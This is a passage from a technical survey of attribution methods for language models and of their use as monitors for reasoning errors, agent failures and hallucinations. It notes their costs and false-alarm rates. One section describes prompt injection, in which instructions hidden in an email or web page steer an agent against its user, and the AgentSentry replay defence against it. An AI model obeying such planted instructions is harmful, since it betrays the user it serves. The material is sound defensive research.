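On VQA 2.0, the token with the most attention counted against the answer in 40% of cases. On all three datasets, the absolute gradient helped at least as much as the sign, which Liu and colleagues emphasize, even though the absolute gradient cannot show that a token counts against the answer. It probably shifts the test to tokens with larger effects, which more often support the prediction. Only the full gradient reduced failures to a few percent.

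Two other common measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did not detect the problem. Explanations that passed and those that failed had similar scores, because these measures combine the effects of many tokens and can hide an error in the top one.

The sign test is also limited, because a method can pass it every time and still omit the largest influence on the decision. If three tokens contribute 6, 1 and −8, a signed method ranks the −8 token first and passes because that token lowers the output. The clamped version omits the −8 token and ranks the 6 token first, but it also passes because that token raises the output.

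### Heads that suppress the correct answer

Negative contributions also come from parts of the model that regularly work against an answer. Earlier work found attention heads that do this in the circuit for indirect object identification. In 2024, McDougall and colleagues described "copy suppression", in which heads reduce the scores of words from the prompt that earlier components predict too strongly. This improves the model's overall calibration.

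In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) looked for suppression in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labelled A or B under a hidden rule, such as A if the numbers add up to more than 7, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Wang changed the rule while keeping the final question fixed, and measured each attention head's direct effect on the model's preference for the correct label. Wang calls heads that supported the correct label "writers" and heads that opposed it "cancellers".

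Wang assigned 54 writer roles and 27 canceller roles across two families of rules and three models, then removed each group on 500 new prompts. Removing the cancellers raised the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.13 to 0.29 and accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while removing the writers lowered the advantage by 0.25 to 0.99.

In the smallest model, on one family of rules, the writers and cancellers almost exactly offset each other. Removing the writers changed the advantage by −0.25, removing the cancellers changed it by +0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. A single score for all these heads would be close to zero, as if they did nothing. Clamped scores for individual heads would show the writers but make the cancellers look inactive.

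The accuracy gains should be interpreted with some caution because the models answered only 55% to 61% of prompts correctly before any removal. If the prompts drew numbers and rules evenly, always giving the more common label would be right about 61% of the time for one family and 71% for the other. Some of the gain could therefore come from a general shift towards that label. There is stronger evidence that the two groups have opposite effects, since this held in every setting on all five further samples of prompts.

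Wang also ranked heads by the absolute effect of replacing them with their average output. On the first family of rules, the top 20 heads in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the second, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers. The absolute effects alone would not show that the ranking had found mostly opponents on the first family and mostly supporters on the second.

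An operator cannot solve this with a permanent list of suppressing heads, because the sign of a head's contribution can change with the input and has to be determined each time. One group of heads that were cancellers in the number task supported the correct answer when the model had to supply antonyms, and removing that group lowered the answer's logit by 1.56.

Attention weights alone do not provide it either. In each setting, Wang took the canceller with the most negative average contribution, kept its attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors among positions. This removed 52% to 83% of its negative contribution. At that head, attention rollout would have given the same map before and after the shuffle.

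### Models that can subtract a meaning

A Backpack language model builds attribution into its design. It gives every token several fixed "sense" vectors, and its output is a weighted sum of the senses of all tokens so far. A transformer underneath computes the weights. The contribution of sense ℓ of token j to the logit of a word w is

Aⱼˡ · (Cⱼˡ · E_w)

where Aⱼˡ is the weight, Cⱼˡ the sense vector and E_w the embedding of w. In the original design, a softmax makes all the weights positive. This doesn't make the attributions non-negative, because the product of a sense vector and a word's embedding can still be negative. But the model can't subtract an unwanted sense.

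Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, removed this restriction by computing the weights as a difference of two softmaxes:

Aˡ = softmax₁ − λₗ · softmax₂

The model learns λₗ for each sense. In a sentence about finance, the weight on the river sense of "bank" fell to −0.50, while the weight on the finance sense rose to +0.46. The original design could only reduce the river sense's weight towards zero.

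In the main 70-million-parameter model, 45% of the total absolute weight was negative. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 23.52, compared with 24.60 for the original Backpack and 21.09 for an ordinary transformer of similar size. Negative weights alone did not produce the improvement over the original Backpack, since another signed rule with 39% negative weight scored 24.72. The improvement shrank from 4.4% to 2.5% as the models grew to 350 million parameters.

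To test the attributions, Skianis and colleagues removed the ten highest-scoring sense-position pairs, one at a time, at 300 places in the text. The predicted and measured changes in the logit agreed to about one part in a million. The original Backpack's attributions were just as exact, because both models add up their senses linearly. When a nonlinear network followed the sum, the typical error rose to 44–48%. Exactness therefore depends on the linear sum, not on whether the weights can be negative.

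Like CP-LRP, these attributions treat the attention weights as fixed, so they do not predict the effect of deleting a word, which would also change those weights.

Clamping had a much larger effect. Skianis and colleagues set the negative weights in the trained models to zero and rescaled the rest to keep the same total. Perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350 in the smallest model, from 23.2 to 252 in the middle one and from 20.0 to 376 in the largest. But a Backpack trained with only positive weights was just 1 point worse than the signed one. A model can therefore learn to do without negative weights, but one that has learned to use them barely works with its positive weights alone.

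The loss rose after words with one meaning (by 2.45) as well as after words with eight or more (by 2.24). It rose most after word fragments, punctuation and other tokens outside the dictionary. The negative weights therefore do more than cancel the wrong sense of "bank", and a monitor could not safely ignore them in ordinary text.

### One map or two

A single non-negative score is enough for choosing where to look. An operator who plans to remove the top few tokens will learn from the experiment whether they support or oppose the prediction. The gradient norm, for example, did well at finding shortcuts planted in BERT. Absolute values suit finding any strong dependence, while clamped scores suit finding the passage that supports an answer.

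When the operator needs to know how close a decision was, or what the model overrode, two maps can keep the scores readable without losing the sign:

Rᵢ⁺ = max(Rᵢ, 0), Rᵢ⁻ = max(−Rᵢ, 0)

One map shows evidence for the output, and the other shows evidence against it. In the earlier example, the first map is (6, 1, 0) for both inputs, while the second is (0, 0, 5) for one and (0, 0, 8) for the other. The split needs no extra backward pass, but it must be made after a signed pass. Propagating positive and negative relevance separately from the start would lose the paths through two negative weights, and both maps could collapse as the altered DeepLIFT did.

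Two token maps still hide opposing contributions from the same token. If one head uses a word to add 5 to the output and another uses it to subtract 5, the word's total is zero in both maps. Splitting the scores by head before adding them would reveal the conflict. Near-cancellations also remain a problem, since contributions of 100 and −99.9 could still appear as 1,000 in one map and 999 in the other.

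A monitor should also keep the total of each map. If it converts each map to percentages of its total, the evidence against the output becomes (0, 0, 100%) whether the third token contributed −5 or −8, and the two opposite decisions look the same again.

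## How small and how cheap an explanation can be

A shorter explanation does not necessarily take less compute to produce. Finding a three-word explanation can take thousands of model runs, while a single backward pass can score every token in a long prompt. Size matters to the person reading the explanation, but compute determines whether it is practical for an operator to produce one for every request.

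### The cost of explaining one answer

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters that reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens and generates 500 more. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. If we ignore the part of attention that grows with the square of the text's length, generation takes

2 · (8 × 10⁹) · 1,500 = 2.4 × 10¹³ operations

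A backward pass takes about as many operations as a forward pass over the same text. In training it takes twice as many, because training also needs gradients for the weights. One backward pass is enough to explain the sum of the logits of all 500 generated tokens. Explaining each token separately takes 500 backward passes, each covering 1,250 tokens on average, for a total of 10¹⁶ operations, about 400 times as many as generation takes.

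| Method | Extra passes | Cost relative to generation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | none | about 0.0000005 |
| LRP, whole answer as one target | 1 backward | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, whole answer as one target | 20–300 forward and backward | 40–600 |
| LRP, each generated token separately | 500 backward | about 400 |
| LOO on the prompt tokens | 1,000 forward | about 1,000 |

For each token, the probe multiplies one internal vector by a list of weights. If the vector has 4,096 numbers, this takes about 12 million operations for the whole text.

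Treating the whole answer as one target keeps LRP's compute manageable, but a prompt token that supports one generated word and opposes another may then get a score near zero. When each generated token needs its own explanation, LRP's advantage over LOO is much smaller than it first appears. One forward pass gives the probabilities of all 500 generated tokens, so the 1,000 LOO passes explain all of them, using about two and a half times as much compute as LRP.

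Working with sentences reduces the compute that both methods need. If the prompt has 50 sentences and the answer has 25, removing one sentence at a time takes 75 forward passes. LRP needs 25 backward passes, one for each sentence of the answer, which together take about 21 times as much compute as generation.

### Memory

During generation, a serving system normally keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens and discards most other internal values. A backward pass needs many of the discarded values, such as the inputs to the activation functions. In a model with 32 layers, each layer might have keys and values of 1,024 numbers each per token, and an MLP with two branches of 14,336 numbers each per token. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for 1,500 tokens would take up 0.2 gigabytes, and the MLP branches alone would take up 2.75 gigabytes. For a server handling 50 such requests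 at once, the keys and values would take up about 10 gigabytes, and keeping the MLP branches would add almost 140 gigabytes.

The operator can instead run the finished text through the model again when someone wants an explanation. This adds a forward pass, so one LRP explanation takes about twice as much compute as generation. Only the requests being explained need the extra memory.

LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the project page of the AttnLRP software, gives the memory requirement as proportional to the square root of the number of layers. The usual method is to store values only at every few layers and recompute the rest in blocks. With blocks of six layers, the MLP values in the example would shrink from 2.75 to about 0.5 gigabytes, but the recomputation would add roughly one more forward pass. Each pass takes longer in a deeper network, so the page's claim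 that compute does not grow with the number of layers can be true only of the number of passes.

Besides compute and memory, LRP may require a paid licence. According to the licence note on the LXT page, it is patented and free only for personal and scientific use. Attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed towards the first token, according to the same page.

### Learned explainers

A small network can avoid the backward pass by predicting token scores from values that the forward pass already produces. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) proposes such a network, ExpNet, for BERT classifiers. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the attention from the special classification token to that token, and from that token back to it, in each of the 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The network has 417 parameters in total.

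ExpNet learns from words that people, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked as reasons for the correct label, rather than from another attribution method. Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third, using words that people had marked. The tasks were film reviews (SST-2), ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). The table shows the speed and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

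| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 | 13.9 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 | 19.2 |
| LRP | 0.339 | 0.355 | 0.372 | 2.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 | 0.2 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 | 0.1 |

ExpNet was almost five times as fast as LRP and had the highest F1 score on all three tasks. But those scores were between 0.40 and 0.47, so it reproduced the human choices only roughly.

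The comparison also favoured ExpNet because it could mark any number of words, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number per text. On CoLA this number was 15, and LRP's recall was 1.0 with a precision of only 0.216, so it was probably marking nearly every word. Some gradient-based methods beat ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain when measured by AUROC, which does not depend on how many words a method marks.

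A more serious problem for monitoring is that Mihaila tested only plausibility, meaning agreement with people. He argues that this is a more principled measure in high-stakes settings than removal tests, which create unnatural inputs and may let other parts of the model compensate for the missing words. Both problems are real, but human labels don't solve them. If BERT classified a review by an irrelevant word, training would still push ExpNet towards the words a person would have chosen. The training set also included only texts that the model had classified correctly, whereas a monitor is most useful when the model is wrong.

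### Partial passes for reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method for finding which steps influenced later ones. It removes one unit, such as a sentence, at a time, measures the average log-probability of the tokens in every later unit, and fits a linear model to the changes. One forward pass per unit is enough to score all pairs of earlier and later units. Doubling the number of passes by also removing two units at once improved the results by only about 1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

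Wei and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that needs only one full forward pass. To imitate the removal of a unit, it sets the attention weights on that unit to zero in a single layer and rescales the others to sum to one:

O′ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ / (1 − q)

Here i runs over the remaining tokens, pᵢ and vᵢ are their original weights and values, and q is the total weight on the removed unit. The result goes through that layer's MLP and then to the unembedding matrix, skipping all later layers. In the 8-billion-parameter example, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each partial pass would take about 3% of the operations of a full pass.

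This gives exactly the right output for a single attention step. In a full model, however, the removed unit has already influenced the keys and values of later tokens, and the partial pass does not undo that.

To compare the methods, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the earlier units in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the drop in log-probability, where higher values are better.

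| Method, GSM8K | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, full passes | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Partial passes | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |
| Partial passes, fine-tuned | 101.4 | 111.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 |
| Asking GPT-OSS-120B, with an example | 135.8 | 142.6 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

The better partial version reached only 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's score. Fine-tuning the shortened network on AttriCoT's measurements from ten problems helped one model and slightly hurt the other three. Even these figures may be optimistic, because they come from whichever layer worked best on this dataset. The comparison also has no random-ranking baseline, so it is unclear how much of the partial version's score reflects useful information. Partial passes did about as well as many of the attempts to have a language model rank the units, with much less computation.

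### Keeping only the largest scores

The simplest way to make an explanation smaller is top-k truncation, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values. Take scores of 6, 1 and −5, which add up to an output of 2. The top score is 300% of the output, while the top two add up to 50% of it. If absolute values are used instead, the top score is 50% of the total and the top two are 92%. Anyone reporting a truncated explanation should therefore say which share they are using and list the total of the dropped scores separately.

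Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out the same problem with Shapley values, which no longer add up to the output after truncation. The selected tokens' share of the relevance or Shapley value doesn't predict what the model would do with only those tokens, so finding that out requires a sufficiency test.

Attribution graphs are harder to shorten, because a feature may affect the output only through other features. One pruning procedure takes the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescales them to sum to one. If the matrix A holds these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

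A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The procedure then keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output until they reach a chosen share of the total.

Suppose features a, b and c contribute +4, −3 and +1 to the output. Their shares by absolute value are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. If another feature, d, supplies 80% of the input to a and 20% of the input to b, its influence is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.375 · 0.2 = 47.5%, although it has no direct edge to the output. Pruning c would keep 87.5% of the direct influence, but the remaining contributions would add up to 1 instead of 2, so half of the output would be missing.

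A high share of influence therefore doesn't replace patching everything outside the pruned graph and measuring the output. Any reconstruction-error nodes the graph depends on should also count toward its size.

### Small explanations that fail on their own cases

Instead of truncating a long explanation, we can search for a short one from the start. Koriche and colleagues study linear explanations with at most k nonzero weights. Each input feature is +1 or −1, and the explanation w approximates the model's output f(z) by w · z for inputs z near the original input x. They distinguish two errors:

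fidelity error = E[¼(w · z − f(z))²]

relevance error = E[¼(f(z) − f(x))² | w · z = w · x]

The fidelity error is an average over the whole neighbourhood, while the relevance error covers only the inputs that the explanation does not distinguish from x. For a classifier with outputs of +1 and −1, the relevance error is the share of these inputs that the classifier labels differently from x.

Fidelity error and relevance error can differ widely. Suppose a loan model rejects 99% of nearby applicants but accepts the one whose decision we want to explain. An explanation that predicts rejection for everyone has a fidelity error of 1%. But it groups the accepted applicant with the 99% who were rejected, so its relevance error is 99%.

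Koriche and colleagues exclude such explanations by requiring w · x = f(x), which makes the explanation exact for the original input. LIME does not impose this condition. In their experiments, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their two methods, but both of their methods consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME.

The condition also limits how far the two errors can diverge. If a share p of the neighbourhood is indistinguishable from x, the errors on those inputs contribute p times the relevance error to the fidelity error. The relevance error is therefore at most the fidelity error divided by p. In the neighbourhoods that Koriche and colleagues use, each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), where a larger σ means a narrower neighbourhood. This gives

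relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ · fidelity error

With five features, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. A fidelity error of 1% therefore allows a relevance error of up to 32% at σ = 0, where the neighbourhood includes all inputs equally, but only 1.3% at σ = 3, where it is narrow. A low relevance error does not guarantee a low fidelity error, since an explanation can describe its own cases well and still do badly on others.

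These short explanations can take a lot of compute to produce. Koriche and colleagues prove that minimizing the relevance error exactly is intractable in general for neural networks, so their two methods instead minimize the fidelity error on sampled inputs, and each sample requires a model run. For the faster method, part of the required sample size grows by a factor of 1.6 at σ = 1 and 31 at σ = 3. The narrow neighbourhoods with the best guarantees can therefore need the most runs.

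### Compact proofs

A stricter test is whether an explanation leads to a short proof about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs. A proof's length is the number of operations needed to compute its bound, and a bound is tight if it is close to the true accuracy.

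They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models did this by paying much more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attended to. The table shows the average results for three kinds of proof.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

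The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million, and needs no explanation of how the model works. The cubic proof uses the structure of attention to show that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on a given input. This cuts the number of operations by a factor of about four million but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

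The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the attended number. It replaces part of the attention calculation with simpler approximations and assumes the worst case for accuracy in everything they leave out. The proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but the guarantee falls to 70.2%. It would be only 34.9% if the proof didn't use a better method of bounding the sum of two components.

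A proof therefore tests an explanation's faithfulness as well as its length, because an explanation that misses something important gives a weak guarantee, even if it looks convincing. Gross and colleagues compared sub-cubic proofs that reduce the attention pattern to a single direction, and found tighter bounds for models in which that direction captured more of the pattern.

The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, they had to assume in their proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. With more layers, such errors could build up further.

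*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-up work on *Compact proofs* by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and presents the approach as a way to evaluate any causal explanation of a model's internal mechanism. But the original demonstration covered only models with no MLPs or normalization steps and 8,320 parameters, about a millionth of the number in the cost example. The proofs also require a precise definition of a correct answer and a known distribution of inputs, which an operator rarely has for open-ended conversation.

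## Using explanations to detect known kinds of failure

An operator who has examples of a failure, such as wrong steps in a calculation, can train a monitor to recognize it. Building a monitor from attributions takes five steps:

1. Run the model on examples with known labels, right or wrong.
2. Compute an attribution for each example.
3. Reduce each attribution to a few summary numbers.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers, or set a threshold on one of them.
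5. Test the monitor on new examples, including some from other tasks.

The third step discards most of the explanation, so the choice of summary matters. Suppose a model answers questions from retrieved documents, and the relevance totals are 3 for the documents, 4 for the question and 1 for the answer so far. The documents' share is then 37.5%. A low share could trigger an alarm, since the model may be inventing its answer. Negative totals would distort this share, and taking absolute values first would hide which parts counted against the answer.

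Labels can improve any monitor, so a fair test should compare explanations with simpler baselines that use the same labelled examples. These should include an activation probe, the model's output confidence, and a rule that ignores content, such as flagging long answers. The probe is the most important baseline because a backward pass adds no information beyond what is already in the model's weights and activations. An attribution can therefore outperform a probe on the same activations only by making that information easier to learn from a limited number of labels.

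### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) applied this pipeline to attribution graphs. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), judges whether each written step of a solution is correct.

They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and replaced its MLPs with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP using a small number of active features. Each transcoder had 131,072 features, of which at most 128 were active for any token. CRV builds a graph for the last token of each step, keeps the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarizes them in three groups of numbers:

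- Overall statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the top token and the entropy of the output.
- Node statistics include the average and maximum activation, the average influence and the number of active features in each layer.
- Shape statistics include the density of the graph and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

A classifier made of many small decision trees then predicts whether the step is wrong.

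The steps came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. Errors made up 0.2% of 126,624 Boolean steps, 1.2% of 155,434 arithmetic steps and 6.6% of 8,737 GSM8K steps. For the two artificial tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if a program and a larger language model gave it the same label. The GSM8K labels came from the language model alone. In a check on artificial problems, the model's labels matched the human consensus 84% of the time.

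The table shows AUROC. Energy is a confidence measure based on the size of all the logits, and Chain-of-Embedding tracks how the internal vectors change from layer to layer.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Energy | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Chain-of-Embedding, complex version | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
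| Two-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

CRV clearly beat every method it was compared with on all three tasks, but to catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it would have to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms.

The probes were probably weaker than they could have been. Zhao and colleagues averaged the internal vectors over each step and chose the layer that worked best on validation data. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, this was layer 0, the token embeddings, which the model has not yet processed. An average of embeddings records which tokens a step contains but not their order, so it cannot show whether a calculation is right. The Boolean training data also contained only about 200 errors, and a linear probe has 4,096 weights to fit, so CRV's smaller set of summary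 numbers is easier to learn from.

The graph's own contribution is also unclear. On arithmetic, removing the shape statistics lowered AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the overall statistics lowered it to 0.896 and removing the node statistics to 0.883. Some of the overall statistics require no graph. The top token's probability and the entropy come from the model's output, and the total number of active features comes from the transcoders. The comparison did not include a classifier that used only these three statistics.

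It also did not include a rule based on the length or position of a step. Zhao and colleagues dropped everything after the first error in a solution, so a wrong step was always the last one they kept. CRV kept its lead among arithmetic problems of the same size, so problem size does not explain the lead, but the position of a step could still have helped CRV.

### Transfer, interventions and cost

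CRV did much worse on tasks that were missing from its training data:

| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Some of what the monitor learned carried over between the two artificial tasks, arithmetic and Boolean logic, but almost nothing carried over to or from the GSM8K word problems. Training on all three tasks worked well for arithmetic and GSM8K but lowered the Boolean score by 0.11. An operator would therefore need labelled failures from every kind of task the monitor is meant to cover.

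Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two errors. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied 7 by 14. The graph showed that a feature associated with multiplication was very active in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model calculated 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached the correct answer, 147. In the second case, the model answered −42 for −(5 + 4 × 9), and strengthening a multiplication feature corrected the answer to −41.

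These corrections show that the two features affected the answers, but two selected cases cannot show how often this works. Zhao and colleagues also do not report changing other features as a control, so changing an unrelated active feature might have helped too.

CRV takes too much compute for routine monitoring, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Building a graph can involve tracing up to 4,096 features in batches of 16, which takes up to 256 batched backward passes for a single step, or 1,280 for a five-step solution. The researchers also had to train the transcoders first, on 10 billion tokens of text with 32 GPUs.

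### Activations and rules that read no content

Activations did better in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a study of customer-service agents. The agents used tools to help simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run counted as a failure if the database ended up in the wrong state, even when the agent's last message was polite and confident.

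Their monitor measures how far each step's activations lie from the average for successful runs, and scores a run by its most unusual step. It needs no labelled failures. On 660 runs, its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for the number of steps, 0.640 for the length of the transcript and 0.551 for a comparison of the text with successful runs. A language model asked to judge the runs scored 0.433, no better than chance.

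A supervised probe on the activations did worse than this distance measure. The result may not carry over to larger datasets, because only 64 of the runs were successful. The distance measure's lead over counting steps is also uncertain, since their confidence intervals overlap. Its AUROC fell to 0.679 after Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the score that transcript length could predict.

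The activation monitor needs no extra model run, and scoring takes about a millisecond or less on one processor core. But false alarms are again a problem. At a threshold that flags 10% of good runs, only a quarter of the alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

Rules that use no content did even better at a second task, identifying the step where a run went wrong. The table compares always choosing the last step with choosing the step whose activations are most unusual.

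| Agent and task | Always the last step | Most unusual activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, shop | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | 67% | 31% |

The last-step rule is accurate because most of these agents failed by giving up, usually at the end. When no single action made the goal unreachable, as in these failures, the label goes to the point where the agent gave up. In a larger set of 596 failures, replaying the actions confirmed a decisive step in only 66. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures with a confirmed step, the accuracy of the position rules fell to near chance.

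The study proposes reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best position rule, chosen on half of the runs and tested on the other half. Of 30 comparisons across several benchmarks, only six showed a reliable gain, all from language models that judged mathematical solutions. The study did not test attribution graphs or LRP, but its correction applies to any method meant to find the step where a model went wrong.

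### Relevance and hallucination

Models that take images or audio as input sometimes describe things that are not in the input. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses AttnLRP to divide the relevance of each generated token between the text and the image or audio. The text received most of the relevance, and the imbalance tended to be greatest when the model was wrong.

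A low share of relevance on the image could therefore serve as a warning sign. The paper instead uses relevance to change the answer. Before the model generates each token, the method adjusts the keys and values in all layers to reduce

−(1/|P|) Σᵢ log(exp(Φᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Φₖ/τ)) + λ · KL(p′ ‖ p)

Here P is the set of image or audio tokens, i runs over P, k runs over all input tokens, Φ is relevance, and τ and λ are settings. The first term falls as relevance moves from the text to the image. The second keeps the new output probabilities p′ close to the original ones, p. The method discards the adjustments after each token.

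This raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. The best earlier method reached 87.0%. When the same model described images, the rate of sentences with an invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the model also mentioned fewer of the objects actually present (72% instead of 75.2%). Both measures improved on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

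These results support a link between image relevance and hallucination, but they do not show that relevance would detect hallucinations better than output confidence or a probe. Using the same score both to steer the model and to detect hallucinations would also be risky, because once the method has pushed relevance towards the image, a high image share no longer indicates that the model would have relied on the image without that push. The method also needs relevance scores for every generated token, which is the compute-heavy case in the earlier example, and must then differentiate through the relevance calculation.

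### Replaying decisions to find injected instructions

An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, hoping an agent will read them and act against its user's wishes. *AgentSentry*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), looks for such instructions by replaying the agent's decisions. It uses no backward pass, so it also works on models available only through an online service.

Each time a tool returns content, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and replays its next decision under four conditions, without carrying out any action. The conditions vary the user's request and the tool's content. The main comparison keeps the request and replaces the content with a cleaned version. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the action depended on something in the original content. AgentSentry also combines evidence from several tool results, because an injected instruction may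 take effect only later. When it detects an attack, it removes the injected instructions from the content, revises the action and lets the agent continue.

AgentSentry's method is close to leave-one-out (LOO), where the input is a whole piece of content and the output is the agent's next action. It could share LOO's weakness with duplicates. If the same instruction appeared in two emails and AgentSentry cleaned only one, the agent might still propose the harmful action.

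Zhang and colleagues tested the defence with three language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions. None of the attacks succeeded, while the strongest rival defences let through 1.5% to 7.3% on average. The agents completed 76.1% of their tasks under attack, 1.8 to 7.6 percentage points more than with the best rival for each model. On harmless tasks, the false-positive rate was 2.1% to 5.2%. A false alarm does less damage than in a system that stops the agent, because the agent can usually continue with the cleaned content.

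This method requires extra model calls. If each condition runs once, an agent that receives ten tool results needs 40 replays, still far fewer than LOO would need to test every token in those results.

### Diagnosing an error after the fact

Attributions may also help explain an error that someone has already found. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied failures on four benchmarks for instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and coding. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the output. They used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. Depending on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of failures had a suitable pair.

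In 60 of these cases, they masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with CP-LRP, and both methods worked in every case. With plain gradients, it took an average of 3.7 tokens and failed in two cases.

LRP therefore found tokens that the errors depended on. But any change in the top prediction counted as a success, even if the new token was also wrong. The comparison also had no random baseline, so it doesn't show how often masking two arbitrary tokens would have changed the prediction.

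Sorting the failures into types was harder. The most common type, according to the researchers, was giving too little weight to relevant tokens. However, two annotators agreed on the type in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their criteria. After the discussion, they agreed on 83% of 24 coding failures.

The attribution graphs did not provide clear categories either. Tan and colleagues analysed 23 failures that the token scores had not explained. They grouped the failures by how relevance grew through the layers, which gave groups of 13, 7 and 3. These groups matched groups based on where the relevance came from no better than chance, with an agreement score of −0.004 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

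This is consistent with the CRV results, because Tan and colleagues compared failures only with each other. Graphs could still separate wrong steps from correct ones without revealing distinct types of error. Twenty-three cases are also too few to rule out distinct types.

Tan and colleagues also found that relevance shifted towards the correct token in larger models, and took this as evidence that the models had genuinely improved. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because token scores tend to follow the logit difference they explain. When a larger model prefers the correct token, the total relevance will usually change sign whatever the reason for the improvement.

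### Combining a probe with an attribution

These results suggest that a probe could flag a problem and an attribution could then help diagnose it. In the earlier example, explaining a finished answer with LRP took about twice as much compute as generating it. If a probe flagged 10% of answers, explaining only those would add about 20% to the compute used for generation, compared with 200% for explaining every answer. But a flag doesn't identify the wrong token or a better alternative, and Tan and colleagues needed both for their diagnosis.

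Attributions might also make the alarm itself more accurate. Researchers could test this by training one classifier on a probe's score and another on the same score plus attribution summaries, then comparing them on new tasks. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Naagarajan and Streif report this comparison. The best evidence in favour of attributions is that CRV outperformed the probes it was compared with, but those probes were too weak for the result to settle the question.

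### Identifying a case without telling true from false

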